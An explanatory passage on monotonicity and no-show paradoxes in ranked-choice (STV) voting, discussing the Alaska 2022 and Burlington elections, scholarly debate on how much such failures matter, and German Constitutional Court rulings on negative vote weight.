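Camps, Mora and Saumell (2014) argue in *Choosing by Means of Approval-Preferential Voting* that if extra support turns a candidate's win into a loss, this is evidence that at least one of the two results is wrong. They are answering the sceptical objection that a real election is about one particular set of ballots, and nobody cast the altered ballots. Their argument does not establish which result is wrong, so the actual one could still be right.

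Miller's conditions imply that, under STV with three candidates, if the winner X would have lost to Z with more support, Z already beats X head to head on the actual ballots. The same holds for a no-show failure, because the voters who stay home all prefer Z to X. In Alaska, more voters preferred Begich to Peltola than the reverse, and in Burlington 4,067 preferred Montroll to Kiss while 3,477 preferred Kiss. Someone who dismisses hypothetical ballots still has to explain why those majorities should not count. A defender of STV can point out, for instance, that Peltola had by far the most first places, but the disagreement is then about the Condorcet criterion.

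Graham-Squire and McCune defend STV on the grounds that the failures are rare and that exploiting one would require precise knowledge of everyone else's ballots. In November 2022, Alaskans had as good a forecast as voters ever get, since they had just seen a complete count, yet there was little sign of strategic voting and Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. The researchers conclude that such paradoxes "become offensive only in hindsight". They add that a single failure in an important enough contest could outweigh a good record elsewhere, and give the example of Maine, which uses STV to allocate its votes for US president.

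Fox and Bruyns reply that strategy is the wrong thing to worry about, because endorsements, debates and scandals move thousands of votes without anyone intending a paradox. Suppose 6,000 Alaskans had planned to rank Peltola first and Palin second, but decided in the last week to vote for Palin alone. Peltola would then have won because she lost their support. Ballots record only final choices, so nobody can know whether something like this happened. Fox and Bruyns count that as a weakness of STV. It is also a reason for caution, because it means there is no evidence that any actual winner won because of lost votes.

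### Negative vote weight in Germany

German judges have had to decide how much such effects matter legally. In Bundestag elections, each voter had one vote for a local candidate and a second vote for a party list. The second votes determined each party's share of seats, but a party that won more local seats in a state than its share kept the extra ones, called overhang seats. Because of how the law offset local seats against list seats, a party with overhang seats in one state could lose a seat by gaining second votes.

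The Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act* (2008), a summary of its judgment of 3 July 2008, reports that the Social Democrats could have won one more seat in the 2005 election with about 19,500 fewer second votes in Hamburg. The court held that this effect violated the equality and directness of elections. An electoral system may give some votes no effect on the result, as majority voting does, but it may not let a vote work against the voter's own aim. The court found that the effect was "not a very rare exception" and usually influenced the result when overhang seats arose, as 16 had in 2005. It let the election stand and gave parliament until 30 June 2011 to change the law.

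Voters had already exploited the effect. One Dresden constituency voted two weeks after the rest of the country in 2005 because a candidate had died. By then everyone knew the other results, and campaigners encouraged Christian Democrat supporters to give their second votes to other parties. The party won the local seat and received 38,208 second votes. With 3,387 more, it would have lost a seat in the national total. This is the situation sceptics call unrealistic, where voters know all the other ballots before casting their own.

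Parliament's replacement law made each state's number of seats depend on how many people voted there, which brought back the same effect. The court struck that law down too. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *New procedure for allocating delegates' seats in the German Bundestag unconstitutional* (2012), the constitution tolerates such effects only in "rare, unavoidable exceptional cases". These rulings concern party lists and don't settle the status of STV. Under the same test, STV's failures in 1 or 2% of single-winner contests could count as rare, but they are avoidable, since scoring rules never produce them.
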